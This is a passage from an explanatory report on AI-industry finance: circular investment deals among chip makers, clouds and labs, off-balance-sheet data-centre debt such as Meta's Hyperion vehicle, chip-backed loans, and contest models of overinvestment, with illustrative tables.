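The links around CoreWeave, a cloud company, are tighter. By September 2025, OpenAI had signed contracts with it worth up to $22.4 billion. CoreWeave buys its chips from Nvidia, which owns about 10% of the company, according to *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI's Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026). Nvidia also has a stake in OpenAI and has promised to rent computing power that CoreWeave cannot sell to others.

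Nvidia has made similar promises to other neoclouds, which it calls AI clouds. These companies buy Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia agrees to rent the resulting capacity, but they may rent it to other customers who pay more. Nvidia's obligation falls as those customers, or its own researchers, use the capacity. These promises totaled $36 billion in July and $32 billion in October.

### Anthropic and its suppliers

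Anthropic has taken money from three cloud companies and from Nvidia. The details became clearer when it filed to sell shares to the public. The amended filing committed it to pay at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. No cash moves until the capacity is ready. The amounts are much larger than what the three companies have pledged to invest:

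| Company | Latest investment pledge, at most | Anthropic's minimum purchases | Pledge as a share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $40bn | $121.3bn | 33% |
| Amazon | $25bn | $110.0bn | 23% |
| Microsoft | $5bn | $44.9bn | 11% |
| Total | $70bn | $276.2bn | 25% |

Much of the $70 billion is also conditional. Amazon paid $5 billion in April 2026 and will add up to $20 billion only if certain milestones are met, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Google's pledge also depends on milestones, Catenaa reported. At least three quarters of the money for these contracts will therefore probably have to come from Anthropic's customers, other investors or lenders. The table leaves out smaller sums that Amazon and Google invested earlier.

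Nvidia and Microsoft both pledged to invest in Anthropic on the same day in November 2025, with Nvidia pledging up to $10 billion. Anthropic's commitment to spend money with Microsoft was $30 billion at the time and has since grown by half. Anthropic received some of the two companies' investment in February 2026, as part of a $30 billion share sale.

The three cloud contracts make up less than a third of Anthropic's total purchase and lease obligations. A later version of the filing listed these at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). $70.7 billion of that is due in the year after September 2026.

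Some announced commitments are much easier to cancel than others. Anthropic's agreement to use SpaceX's Colossus data centres could be worth up to $45 billion, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm inter.capital. Adding such a contract to Anthropic's minimum purchases from Google would mix spending that Anthropic can cancel with spending it is obliged to make.

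### What the BIS counted

Graph 13.C in the June report sorts AI companies' deals into "circular" and "arm's length". It covers multi-year commitments announced by April 2026, with separate bars for labs, hyperscalers and chip makers on a scale that runs to $800 billion. The same commitment can be spending for the buyer and revenue for the seller, so adding the bars together would count some deals twice. BIS economists compiled the figures from company announcements, filings and press reports. They concluded that circular financing and the leasing of data centres from outside developers together make up a "sizeable share" of the sector's financing and future revenue.

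The chart uses a narrower definition of circular financing than the text beside it. The text's definition covers investments by chip makers or hyperscalers in labs or neoclouds, while the chart's footnote covers only investments by hyperscalers in labs. Read literally, the footnote excludes Nvidia's stakes in OpenAI and CoreWeave, which are the best-known examples. In press coverage, The Next Web (2026) gave the wider definition and Fortune (2026) the narrower one.

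Under the narrow definition, the chart would understate how closely the companies depend on each other. It could also overstate how much of the spending suppliers pay for, because a deal counts as circular however small a stake the seller took in exchange for the purchase commitment. For example, the chart may include all of Anthropic's original $30 billion commitment to Microsoft, although Microsoft had pledged to invest at most $5 billion. The chart shows how much business passes between companies with an ownership link, but not how much demand would disappear without the suppliers' money.

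The chart was also soon out of date. Nvidia signed its Ohio guarantees four months after the cut-off, and they would not count as circular under either definition because a guarantee is not an equity stake. If suppliers replace investments with guarantees, a chart like this one could show circular financing falling while the risk to suppliers grows.

### The defence

Defenders of these deals have a good case. Manufacturers have long financed their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers have helped airlines pay for jets. A manufacturer often understands its product better than a bank does and can resell it more easily if the customer stops paying. Buying shares in an AI lab puts less financial pressure on it than lending does, because a struggling lab does not have to repay its shareholders.

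The deals also help both sides plan around shortages. A lab that cannot get chips or electricity cannot train its next model, so it will sign a long contract to secure them. The supplier gets a demand forecast it can use to order memory and reserve factory capacity years ahead. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts in November that some of Nvidia's suppliers might need capital to expand and that helping them was a very good use of the company's money. While chips are scarce, a supplier has little need to create artificial demand, because it could sell the same chips to someone else.

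Customer demand for AI is also real. Anthropic's annualized revenue, its recent sales projected over a year, passed $30 billion by April 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. When Nvidia (2026) reported its results in August, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that "compute is revenue" and that demand now came from many labs, whereas one lab had driven the build-out a year earlier.

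Nvidia's accounts support much of this. It spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to October, when its revenue was about $294 billion. Even if every dollar had come back as chip orders, these investments would account for only a fifth of its sales, and some of the money went to companies that do not buy chips. Its largest customers also have money of their own. Hyperscalers made up $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

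The argument has two weaknesses. First, in the same nine months of the previous year, Nvidia bought $4.95 billion of shares, about 3% of its revenue, so its dependence on companies it finances may be growing fast. Second, hyperscalers buy some of their chips to serve the labs. Amazon can easily pay Nvidia, but its future orders depend partly on Anthropic continuing to rent computing capacity.

### Lucent and Nortel

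The usual comparison is with the makers of telephone and internet equipment around 2000. New telecom companies, many with little revenue, were building networks across the United States. Lucent, then the largest American equipment maker, lent them the money to buy its products. By late 2000 it had promised customers about $8 billion in financing, close to a quarter of its annual sales. Nortel, its Canadian rival, made similar loans on a smaller scale.

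In 1998, Lucent agreed to lend one customer, Winstar, up to $2 billion, which Winstar used to buy Lucent's equipment and services. Lucent also pressed Winstar to take equipment long before Winstar needed it, which helped Lucent meet its quarterly sales targets. When investors stopped funding new telecom companies, Winstar could not pay its debts, and it filed for bankruptcy in April 2001. An American appeals court later upheld a ruling that Lucent had controlled Winstar closely enough to count as an insider and had to return about $188 million.

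Winstar was one of many such failures. As in the worked example, equipment makers wrote off loans while their remaining customers cut orders. Lucent's yearly sales fell by more than half in two years. Vendor loans were only part of the cause, since established phone companies that had borrowed nothing from Lucent also cut their spending. Lucent merged with Alcatel in 2006, and Nortel failed in 2009 after an accounting scandal and years of decline.

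Nvidia's guarantees and its promises to neoclouds total $150 billion, about a third of its yearly sales at the latest quarter's pace and a larger proportion than Lucent's. But Nvidia made $65.3 billion of net profit in that quarter, and at that rate it could pay the whole amount from about seven months' profit. Lucent's promises exceeded its profit in even its best year. Most of Nvidia's guarantees will also take effect gradually from 2028. The danger is that they would fall due in a bust, when Nvidia's profits would be much lower.

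The telecom boom also shows that real demand is not enough to prevent a bust. Internet traffic was growing rapidly in 2000 and kept growing after the crash. Lucent's customers failed because they had built too early, with too much debt, and could not charge enough for the traffic they carried.

### Telling sound deals from inflated ones

Winstar's early deliveries suggest that one warning sign is equipment that customers buy but do not use, but AI companies publish little about how much their chips are used. The fall in Nvidia's promises to neoclouds, from $36 billion to $32 billion, is mildly encouraging because it may mean that outside customers are renting the capacity. But the total also changes when Nvidia signs new agreements or uses the capacity itself.

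The price a supplier pays for its stake also matters. If only suppliers are willing to pay that price, they may be hiding a discount on their products. This is less of a concern for Anthropic, because its February share sale, which valued it at $380 billion, was led by GIC and Coatue, investment firms that don't sell chips. Nvidia and Microsoft took part on a smaller scale. Outside investors can still be wrong about the price.

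Late payment would be another warning sign. Nvidia's customers generally pay soon after delivery, though Nvidia has allowed some with strong credit ratings to take between 90 days and a year. If it offered the same terms to weaker companies, or if unpaid bills grew much faster than sales, it would look more like Lucent.

The most important evidence is how much of a lab's spending its customers will cover, and for how long. Anthropic's revenue comes from people and businesses that use its models. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic's payments to cloud companies are fixed. Anthropic has contracts to buy from its suppliers for years, but no comparable contracts with the customers who are supposed to cover that spending.

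## Data-centre debt held off the balance sheet

A hyperscaler can use a new data centre without buying it or borrowing to build it. A separate company borrows the money, builds the site and rents it to the hyperscaler. That company's debt stays out of the hyperscaler's accounts, although lenders usually agree to the deal because of the hyperscaler's promised payments. BIS economists call such obligations "shadow borrowing".

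### The standard arrangement

The phrase appears in the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a short box in its *Quarterly Review* of March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026) identified the authors as Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov. The structure they describe usually works like this:

1. A group of investors puts money into a new company, often a joint venture or special purpose vehicle. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake.
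2. The vehicle borrows the rest by selling debt privately to credit funds and other large investors. Banks may add credit lines.
3. The vehicle buys or builds the data centre.
4. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, or agrees to buy or reserve computing capacity and power. It may also give the lenders guarantees.
5. The vehicle repays its lenders out of the rent.

The hyperscaler pays rent for years instead of a large sum upfront. It could normally borrow more cheaply in its own name, but the debt would then appear on its balance sheet, and it would own a building it might not want in ten years.

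Trouble could spread in three ways, according to the box. A vehicle might be unable to refinance debt that falls due. Private credit funds might pull back in bad times, just when vehicles needed them. Lenders might also call on the guarantees, and the hyperscaler would then have to pay. Eren (2026) returned to these structures and their spillovers in *Building AI on credit*, BIS Bulletin No. 140, published on 27 October. By then, Eren wrote, companies were financing a rising share of AI capex with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements.

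Some data-centre tenants are not creditworthy enough for lenders to rely on their rent alone. TeraWulf, which builds and runs data centres, rents capacity to Fluidstack, a start-up that serves large AI customers. *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (徐, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Alphabet backs part of Fluidstack's rent and received a stake in TeraWulf. TeraWulf's lenders therefore depend partly on Alphabet, which is neither the borrower nor the tenant.

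### Meta's Hyperion project

The best-known vehicle is paying for Hyperion, a data-centre campus that Meta is developing in Louisiana. The vehicle is a joint venture, announced by Meta in October 2025, with Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm that specializes in private credit. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The budget of about $27 billion covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the chips.

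A vehicle called Beignet Investor borrowed $27.3 billion for the project at 6.58% interest, according to highyieldharry's corporate-debt newsletter, *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*. Press figures for the deal range from $26 billion to $30 billion, partly because some reports came out before the final terms and some seem to include the owners' money. The rating agency S&P gave the bonds an A+, one notch below Meta's rating, because Meta's lease payments will repay them.

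The loan is about as large as the whole construction budget, even though Meta is contributing a fifth of that budget. The vehicle probably borrowed part of the extra money to pay interest until June 2029, when Meta starts paying rent. Interest on the full loan is about $1.8 billion a year.

Blue Owl's funds reportedly added only about $2.5 billion of their own, so debt supplied more than nine tenths of the money. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, explains that moving a data centre into a separate vehicle, as this deal did, can raise the debt on that building even while the hyperscaler's own debt looks low. The paper says such arrangements "transform rather than eliminate risk".

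PIMCO, a large bond investor, bought nearly $18 billion of the bonds, about two thirds of the total. Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion. The vehicle may sell these bonds only to large institutions and does not have to file annual accounts with the American securities regulator, so the public knows much less about it than about Meta.

Beignet's interest rate was roughly a percentage point higher than Meta paid on its own 30-year bonds in the same month. On $27.3 billion, the difference is about $270 million a year, which Meta will in effect pay through its rent. That may be more than it needed to pay, since Beignet's bonds soon rose to about 110% of their original price and their yield fell to 5.68%. According to *Where Are They Now?* (2026), in the property investors' magazine *PREA Quarterly*, investors price this kind of debt "closer to Treasuries than AI".

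### The lease and the guarantee

Meta's rent begins on 1 June 2029, under five consecutive four-year leases. If construction runs late, Meta must still pay the full rent, though it gets credits back gradually, according to *Study*, a blog post on the deal by the investor findvalue23. Meta also pays for cost overruns once spending passes 105% of the budget. The bondholders therefore carry little of the usual construction risk.

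Press accounts differ on how long Meta is committed. City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount* refers to decades of payments, while MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?* says that Meta has no obligation to renew. Meta's announcement supports the second reading, as it describes a four-year initial term "with options to extend", though leaving could be expensive.

Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee, which promises that the campus will be worth at least a certain amount if Meta leaves. Under the lease terms, Meta's departure triggers a sale. If the campus is then worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta pays the difference in cash, up to a cap. MBI Deep Dives described the guarantee as what Meta had to offer to persuade the venture to accept such short leases. The guarantee also made the bonds easier to sell, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop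 Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credited it with fuelling a bidding war among lenders.

The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations in a 20-year arrangement, which includes all four of Meta's chances to leave, after 4, 8, 12 and 16 years. If Meta renews for the last time in 2045, the lease itself binds it for the last four years, until 2049.

### Why the debt stays off Meta's books

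Under American accounting rules, a company must include another entity's debt in its own accounts if it controls the decisions that most affect that entity's finances and has a significant share in its gains or losses. Meta concluded that it does not control the Hyperion venture in this sense, even though it is managing construction and will be the only tenant. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, listed the question as a critical audit matter, one that required especially difficult judgment, but approved the accounts.

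The length of the leases matters too. A company must record a liability for rent, but only once the lease starts and only for the years it is reasonably certain to stay. A single 20-year lease would eventually have put 20 years of rent on Meta's balance sheet. With four-year leases, Meta can record much less:

| Obligation | In Meta's accounts |
|---|---|
| The vehicle's $27.3 billion of bonds | Not included |
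| Rent for the first four years | In the notes until 2029, then a lease liability |
| Rent for later years | Not a liability until Meta renews or is reasonably certain to |
| Residual value guarantee | In the notes, unless a payout becomes "probable" |

The accounting depends on the word "probable", as the blog *Writing · AI / Automation / Tech* (2026) points out. Meta could think there was a one-in-five chance of paying billions of dollars and still record nothing. Someone who looks only at reported borrowing will miss the deal, but a careful reader of the notes can find it, and rating agencies can add such obligations back when they assess Meta's debt.

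### Who loses if Meta leaves

If the vehicle repaid its bonds like a mortgage, in equal yearly payments from 2029 to 2049, it would need about $2.5 billion a year, most of which would at first go on interest. It would still owe about $24 billion after the first four-year lease and about $20 billion after the second. The rent Meta is certain to pay therefore covers only a small part of the debt, and the lenders depend on Meta either renewing the lease or honouring its guarantee.

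The next table assumes that Meta leaves in 2033, that it has guaranteed a value equal to the remaining $24 billion of debt, and that its payment is capped at $16 billion. The cap is invented, and the example leaves out sale costs.

| $ billion | High price | Low price | Very low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus sells for | 26 | 12 | 5 |
| Meta pays under the guarantee | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Lenders receive | 24 | 24 | 21 |
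| Lenders lose | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Left for the owners | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The owners, including Meta with its 20% stake, lose their investment before the lenders lose anything. Meta then absorbs most of the remaining loss, and the lenders lose money only if the price is low enough for the guarantee to reach its cap.

The price could be very low. If Meta left because it had overestimated the demand for AI, other companies would probably have spare capacity too, and few of them would want an enormous campus in rural Louisiana. An empty data centre with a large power connection would still be worth something, perhaps a lot if electricity remained scarce.

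The lenders would be worse off if Meta itself could not pay. That is hard to imagine today, but 徐 reported that S&P changed its outlook on Meta's rating from stable to negative on 30 October 2026, citing uncertainty about Meta's capital spending and free cash flow. The Hyperion bonds take their rating from Meta's, so a downgrade of Meta would probably lower theirs too.

### How large the promises are

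The US Federal Reserve examined data-centre borrowing closely for the first time in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 2026. It studied Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The seven companies had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They had also taken on more than $2 trillion in residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which require a customer to pay whether or not it uses what it ordered. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected the companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year.

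The Fed warned that its $3 trillion is undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt, so adding the two to get almost $4 trillion would overstate what the companies owe. Rent of $100 million a year for 20 years counts as $2 billion in such a total, but a company earning 6% interest could cover it with about $1.15 billion today. The companies will also receive something for much of this money, such as chips or the use of a building.

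Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it is their own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies make up only about 4%, or roughly $120 billion. Nvidia's promises to OpenAI's landlord in Ohio could account for most of those guarantees.

This makes the $3 trillion less alarming as a measure of hidden debt, but a company that must pay for a data centre it no longer needs has much the same problem as one that must repay a loan.

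Mark Habib, who oversees digital infrastructure at S&P, said in October that the largest hyperscalers may be more exposed to AI debt than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

### Loans against chips

The Hyperion bonds do not pay for the computers, which make up most of the cost of an AI data centre. But Van Nieuwerburgh notes that financing methods first used for buildings are now spreading to chips.

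In a typical chip-backed loan, a neocloud sets up a subsidiary that buys the chips and rents them to a customer under a contract lasting several years. The lender takes the chips and the contract as security. CoreWeave made such loans well known in 2023, when it raised $2.3 billion from lenders led by Magnetar and Blackstone. Much stronger companies have since taken them up. 徐 reported that Amazon announced in the autumn of 2026 that it would arrange up to $80 billion of financing secured on the hardware it buys.

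The lender's safety depends on whether the borrower repays the loan faster than the chips lose value. Take a cluster of chips that costs $100 million and a loan of $70 million, repaid in equal parts over five years. If the chips lose their value evenly over six years, the lender always has enough security. If they lose 40% of their remaining value each year, it does not:

| End of year ($ million) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
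|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan still owed | 56 | 42 | 28 | 14 | 0 |
| Chips' value, falling evenly over six years | 83 | 67 | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| Chips' value, falling 40% a year | 60 | 36 | 22 | 13 | 8 |

Even with the faster fall, the shortfall is never more than about $6 million, because the borrower is repaying quickly. The lender loses that money only if the customer also stops paying. The risk is greater with a longer loan, or one repaid mostly at the end.

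People disagree about which row is closer to the truth. Michael Burry, an investor who made a fortune betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that technology companies were overestimating how long their chips would last, because Nvidia was releasing better ones at least every two or three years. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation, the yearly cost of wear and ageing, by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, similarly argues that lenders are relying on collateral "with a short clock".

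CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, replied that the company's A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, were fully booked. He said that when a contract for a batch of newer H100 chips ended, another customer took them at 95% of the original price. The hyperscalers disagree about how long servers last. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI was changing so fast, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years.

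A chip can keep working and earning rent long after better ones exist, because many AI tasks do not need the newest hardware. But an old chip uses more electricity for the same work, so an owner who cannot get more power may replace it while it still works. Its resale value can also fall faster than its rent, because what a buyer will pay depends on what the chip can earn in future years.

Intrator's evidence is a weak guide to an AI bust because it comes from a time of shortage, when customers who cannot get new chips will pay well for old ones. In a bust, AI companies would stop paying for computing power and the price of used chips would fall at the same time, so lenders' collateral would lose value just when they needed it.

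Chip makers sometimes reduce this risk for lenders by guaranteeing the chips' future value, which moves the loss from the lender to the chip maker. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), also for Yicai, reports that the Fed found chip makers often do this to help AI companies buy their products.

### One asset, several lenders

The BIS economists also warned in the June report that a company may pledge the same asset as collateral more than once. The Next Web listed poorly disclosed pledging, along with capex and circular financing, among the systemic risks the BIS had flagged.

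Suppose the company that owns the $100 million cluster borrows $70 million against it from one lender, then another $70 million against it from a second lender who doesn't know about the first loan. Each lender thinks it is protected because the chips are worth $30 million more than its loan, but the company owes $140 million against $100 million of chips. The company fails before repaying anything, and the cluster sells for $50 million. The lenders lose $90 million between them, compared with $20 million if there had been only one loan.

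How the two lenders share the loss depends on the law. If the earlier lender has a valid first claim, it recovers the whole $50 million and loses $20 million, while the later lender loses its entire $70 million. If their claims rank equally, each loses $45 million. Either could recover a little more if the company has other assets.

Borrowers can honestly pledge the same asset twice. Homeowners do it when they take out second mortgages, and companies do something similar with their equipment. The later lender knows it will be paid last and charges more for the risk. The practice becomes a problem when a lender does not know who else has a claim on the asset.

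Public registers are supposed to prevent this. In the United States, a lender records a lien, its claim on equipment, by filing a notice with the state where the borrower is registered. Other lenders can search for the notice, and if two have claims on the same equipment, the one that filed first generally has priority. A careful lender in the example would have searched the register and found the earlier loan.

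The system works less well when the borrower has a complicated corporate structure. Lenders file notices under the borrower's name, so a search can miss a claim if the borrower has moved the chips from one subsidiary to another. A notice may describe the collateral only as "all equipment" and need not give the size of the loan. Lenders often rely on the borrower's own lists of serial numbers to find out which chips secure which loan, and a search of the register may not show that a list is false.

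Two American bankruptcies in September 2025 made lenders worry about this. First Brands, a car-parts maker, collapsed with more than $10 billion of liabilities, and its new managers began investigating whether it had used the same customer invoices to raise money more than once. Tricolor sold used cars and lent its customers the money to buy them. Prosecutors charged its founder with fraud that December, alleging that the company had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral when it had only about $1.4 billion.

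No comparable case seems to have come to light in AI finance. The fear that AI companies are pledging the same chips twice is an inference from other industries, and the comparison is imperfect. Tricolor's collateral was a large number of small car loans, which exist mainly as entries in a database. Chips sit in a building that a lender's inspector can visit, and a single large customer often rents them.

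Special purpose vehicles also give lenders some protection. A well-designed vehicle owns one set of assets, cannot borrow from anyone else without its lenders' permission, and receives its rent in an account the lenders control. Its lenders would be harder to cheat than those of an ordinary company with hundreds of bank accounts.

A more likely problem in AI finance is that several lenders have valid, properly registered claims on different assets that all depend on the same customer. One may have a claim on the chips, another on the building, and a third on the parent company's shares in the vehicle. Each lender may think it has enough security, but if the customer stops paying rent, all three could lose money at once.

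## Why competing firms may overbuild

Nearly all the companies in these deals are building for the same future customers. Each can have sound reasons to build even if the industry as a whole builds too much. The BIS economists feared that a race for a few dominant positions could lead to this. Hernández de Cos went further, warning that competition for market share may already have caused over-investment, according to 金融界's *BIS警告：AI投资热潮或酿系统性风险* (2026).

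The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* describes the companies' reasoning. The first to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, could earn enormous returns. A company may therefore feel that spending slowly and cautiously is no better than not spending at all.

### A textbook contest

Economists study this kind of rivalry with contest models. In the simplest one, n equal firms compete for a prize worth V. Each firm decides how much to spend, no firm recovers what it spends, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The example below is not the BIS's model.

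If a firm spends x and its rivals spend R between them, its expected profit is:

V × x/(x + R) − x

An extra dollar of spending raises the firm's chance of winning by R/(x + R)². The firm keeps spending until that extra chance times V equals one dollar. When the firms are identical, R equals (n − 1)x, and each firm spends V(n − 1)/n². Together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

With five firms and a prize of $2 trillion, each firm spends $320 billion and the total is $1.6 trillion. A one-in-five chance of winning $2 trillion is worth $400 billion, so each firm expects to make $80 billion. No firm can do better by changing its own budget, although all five would do better if they cut their budgets together:

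| $ billion | One firm's spending | Its chance of winning | Its expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five spend the same | 320 | 20% | 80 |
| One firm halves its spending | 160 | 11% | 62 |
| One firm spends half as much again | 480 | 27% | 65 |
| All five halve their spending | 160 | 20% | 240 |

A joint cut would be hard to sustain. If the other four firms spent only $160 billion each, the fifth would do best by spending about $490 billion, which would raise its expected profit to around $375 billion. A formal agreement to build less would probably also break competition law.

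If the prize turns out to be worth only $1 trillion, the sector loses $0.6 trillion, because the firms have already spent $1.6 trillion. If they had known the true value in advance, they would have spent $0.8 trillion and made a profit.

The firms in this example never plan to spend more than the prize is worth, and each expects to make money. But the more firms compete, the less the prize's value can fall before they lose money as a group. Two firms would spend $1 trillion on the $2 trillion prize, so its value could halve before they lost money. Five firms would lose money if the value fell by more than a fifth, and ten firms if it fell by more than a tenth.

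Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, a paper for the Indian policy institute Takshashila, calls the AI boom a "strategic trap", arguing that investing heavily is the best choice for any large firm whatever its rivals do. The simple contest supports a weaker claim, since a firm in it should spend nothing if its rivals are already spending $2 trillion between them. The contest explains why no company wants to cut its budget alone, but not why the hyperscalers repeatedly raised their budgets in 2026, unless they also came to expect a larger prize or to think that spending has more effect on who wins it.

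Companies may race even when they expect to lose money by it. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model of AI safety in which firms keep racing towards artificial general intelligence even after its expected value becomes negative. Since a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, they may as well try to win. Something similar could apply to data centres. A firm that stays out of the textbook contest loses nothing, but Google might lose part of its search business to a rival's chatbot. If it expected to lose $100 billion that way, it would be rational for it to accept an expected loss of up to $100 billion on AI to prevent this.

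### The model behind the June report

The textbook contest exaggerates the waste because it assumes that spending only decides who wins, while data centres also run services that people want. *The AI investment race*, a working paper by BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul and the source for one of the June report's charts, accounts for this. Its model measures how far competing firms invest beyond the socially efficient level when they compete for a few dominant positions instead of a single prize.

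In the model, firms can also commit money early to gain a head start. An example, again not from the paper, shows why they might. A company can build a $100 billion data centre now, or wait a year to see whether demand is strong or weak. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the site would earn $180 billion if demand is strong and $60 billion if it is weak.

- If the company builds now, it expects a profit of $20 billion, but has an even chance of losing $40 billion.
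- If it waits and its rival waits too, it builds only if demand is strong. Its expected profit is then $40 billion, and it cannot lose.
- If it waits while its rival builds and takes half its customers, even strong demand would bring in only $90 billion. The company never builds, and earns nothing.

A company that expects its rival to build will build too, rather than wait to see how much demand there is. The BIS warned in June 2026 that shortages can add to the pressure to build by pushing companies to sign long contracts for scarce electricity and chips, which leave them more exposed if demand disappoints.

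Debt and circular stakes let firms commit more money sooner, but they also increase the damage if the investment disappoints. A company that borrowed to buy chips may have to sell them to repay its lenders, while one that paid cash can keep them and wait for demand to recover. AI hardware has few other uses, so the natural buyers are other AI companies, which would have spare chips and debts of their own. *The AI investment race* draws on Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's 1992 argument that specialised assets sell for very little when the whole industry is in trouble. In the paper's model, losses from these fire sales grow with the amount of debt.

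Rungcharoenkitkul based the model's numbers on company accounts and disclosed deals. On conservative assumptions, firms in the model invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, so if the sector spent $3 trillion, $1 trillion would be excess. If customers respond less to lower prices, firms invest about three times the efficient amount, and $2 trillion of that $3 trillion would be excess.

The elasticity of demand matters because companies have to cut prices to sell the extra capacity. If the sector offers 10% more computing power and demand is elastic (an elasticity of 2), the price falls by about 5% and total revenue rises by about 5%. If demand is inelastic (0.5), the price falls by about 17% and revenue falls by about 9%. A single company may still gain from expanding, because it takes customers from its rivals and they bear much of the fall in price.

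Two other results are that larger booms end in deeper busts and that the rush to commit money early makes a bust more likely. The boom continues only if AI proves highly productive.

### How one failure could spread

*The AI investment race* uses a network analysis to trace how losses at one company spread to others through their financial links. In the model, a failure spreads most easily when the links run through a few large companies.

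Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) have since measured the real links more fully in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, a BIS bulletin published on 1 October. They combined data on investments and supply contracts for 1,246 AI firms and found 972 investment relationships between AI firms from 2021 to 2025. Deals with at least one AI firm among the investors made up 55.2% of the value of all investment in AI firms.

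The bulletin counts a relationship as circular if the investor and the company it invested in also did business together at any time in those five years. This definition is broader than the one behind the June report's chart of circular financing. Circular deals made up only 16.1% of the deals between AI firms but 46.4% of the value, so the average circular deal was several times larger than the average of the others. In 64% of cases, the investor was a supplier to the company it invested in. Because value is concentrated in large deals, the network resembles the kind in which losses spread most easily in the model.

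The percentages by value probably overstate how much money the AI firms put in. Frost and colleagues could see the size of each deal but not how much each investor contributed. If a chip maker puts $1 billion into a $30 billion share sale by one of its customers, the whole $30 billion counts as circular, even if pension funds supplied the rest.

The type of link also matters. A bank that cannot collect its loans may be unable to repay its own lenders, which can start a chain of defaults. A company that loses the value of a shareholding is poorer but owes no more than before, so a lab's failure would bring down a shareholder only if that shareholder had heavy debts or lost a great deal of business at the same time. The more likely victims of a chain of failures are therefore indebted companies such as CoreWeave, and their lenders, rather than Microsoft.

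### The chart of gains and losses

The June report used the model for a chart, Graph 11.B, of how the AI sector's finances change as it invests more. The horizontal axis shows total AI capex committed from 2025 to 2030, from $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. The vertical axis shows what the BIS calls the "net economic surplus", which is the sector's revenue minus its capex and the cost of servicing its debt. There are two scenarios:

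| Scenario | What the model assumes |
|---|---|
| "AI delivers" | The sector earns its full revenue |
| "AI disappoints" | Productivity falls by 50%, some partnerships between hyperscalers and labs dissolve, and indebted firms sell assets cheaply |

The surplus falls as competition pushes capex higher, because each extra dollar mostly helps one company take business from another and adds less than a dollar to the sector's total revenue. If AI disappoints, the surplus can turn negative, as it did in the textbook example when the prize halved.

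The chart marks Jensen Huang's projection of $3–4 trillion. As Nvidia's chief executive at the time, he had a reason to give a high number, but the analysts' forecasts in the OECD's report are no lower, at $4.1 trillion. Not all of that $4.1 trillion is for AI, but the industry still seems to be heading for the right-hand side of the chart, where the surplus is smallest.

The second scenario combines weaker technology with the unwinding of partnerships and debts, so it does not show how much of the loss comes from each. This matters for policy because regulators can influence leverage but can do very little about whether AI works.

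### Is AI a winner-take-most market?

An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2025) described the race to build the best AI as "a winner-take-all game with strong network effects", but chatbots have few network effects. A service has them if it becomes more useful as more people join, as a telephone system does. A chatbot does not become much better for one person because the neighbours use it too, although the company behind it can learn from its users and attract developers who build on its models.

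So far, AI labs have found it hard to keep a lead. OpenAI was clearly ahead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but Google, Anthropic and others caught up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. R1 was open-weight, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computers. Prices also fell quickly. OpenAI originally charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. By late 2024 it charged $2.50 for GPT-4o, a better model. Huang's remark that demand for chips now comes from many labs fits this pattern.

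Other parts of the industry are more concentrated. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have well over half of the cloud market. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, whose work *The AI investment race* cites, described fierce competition between the leading AI labs but also economies of scale that could concentrate the market for models later. A lab whose AI could speed up its own research might also turn a small lead into a large one.

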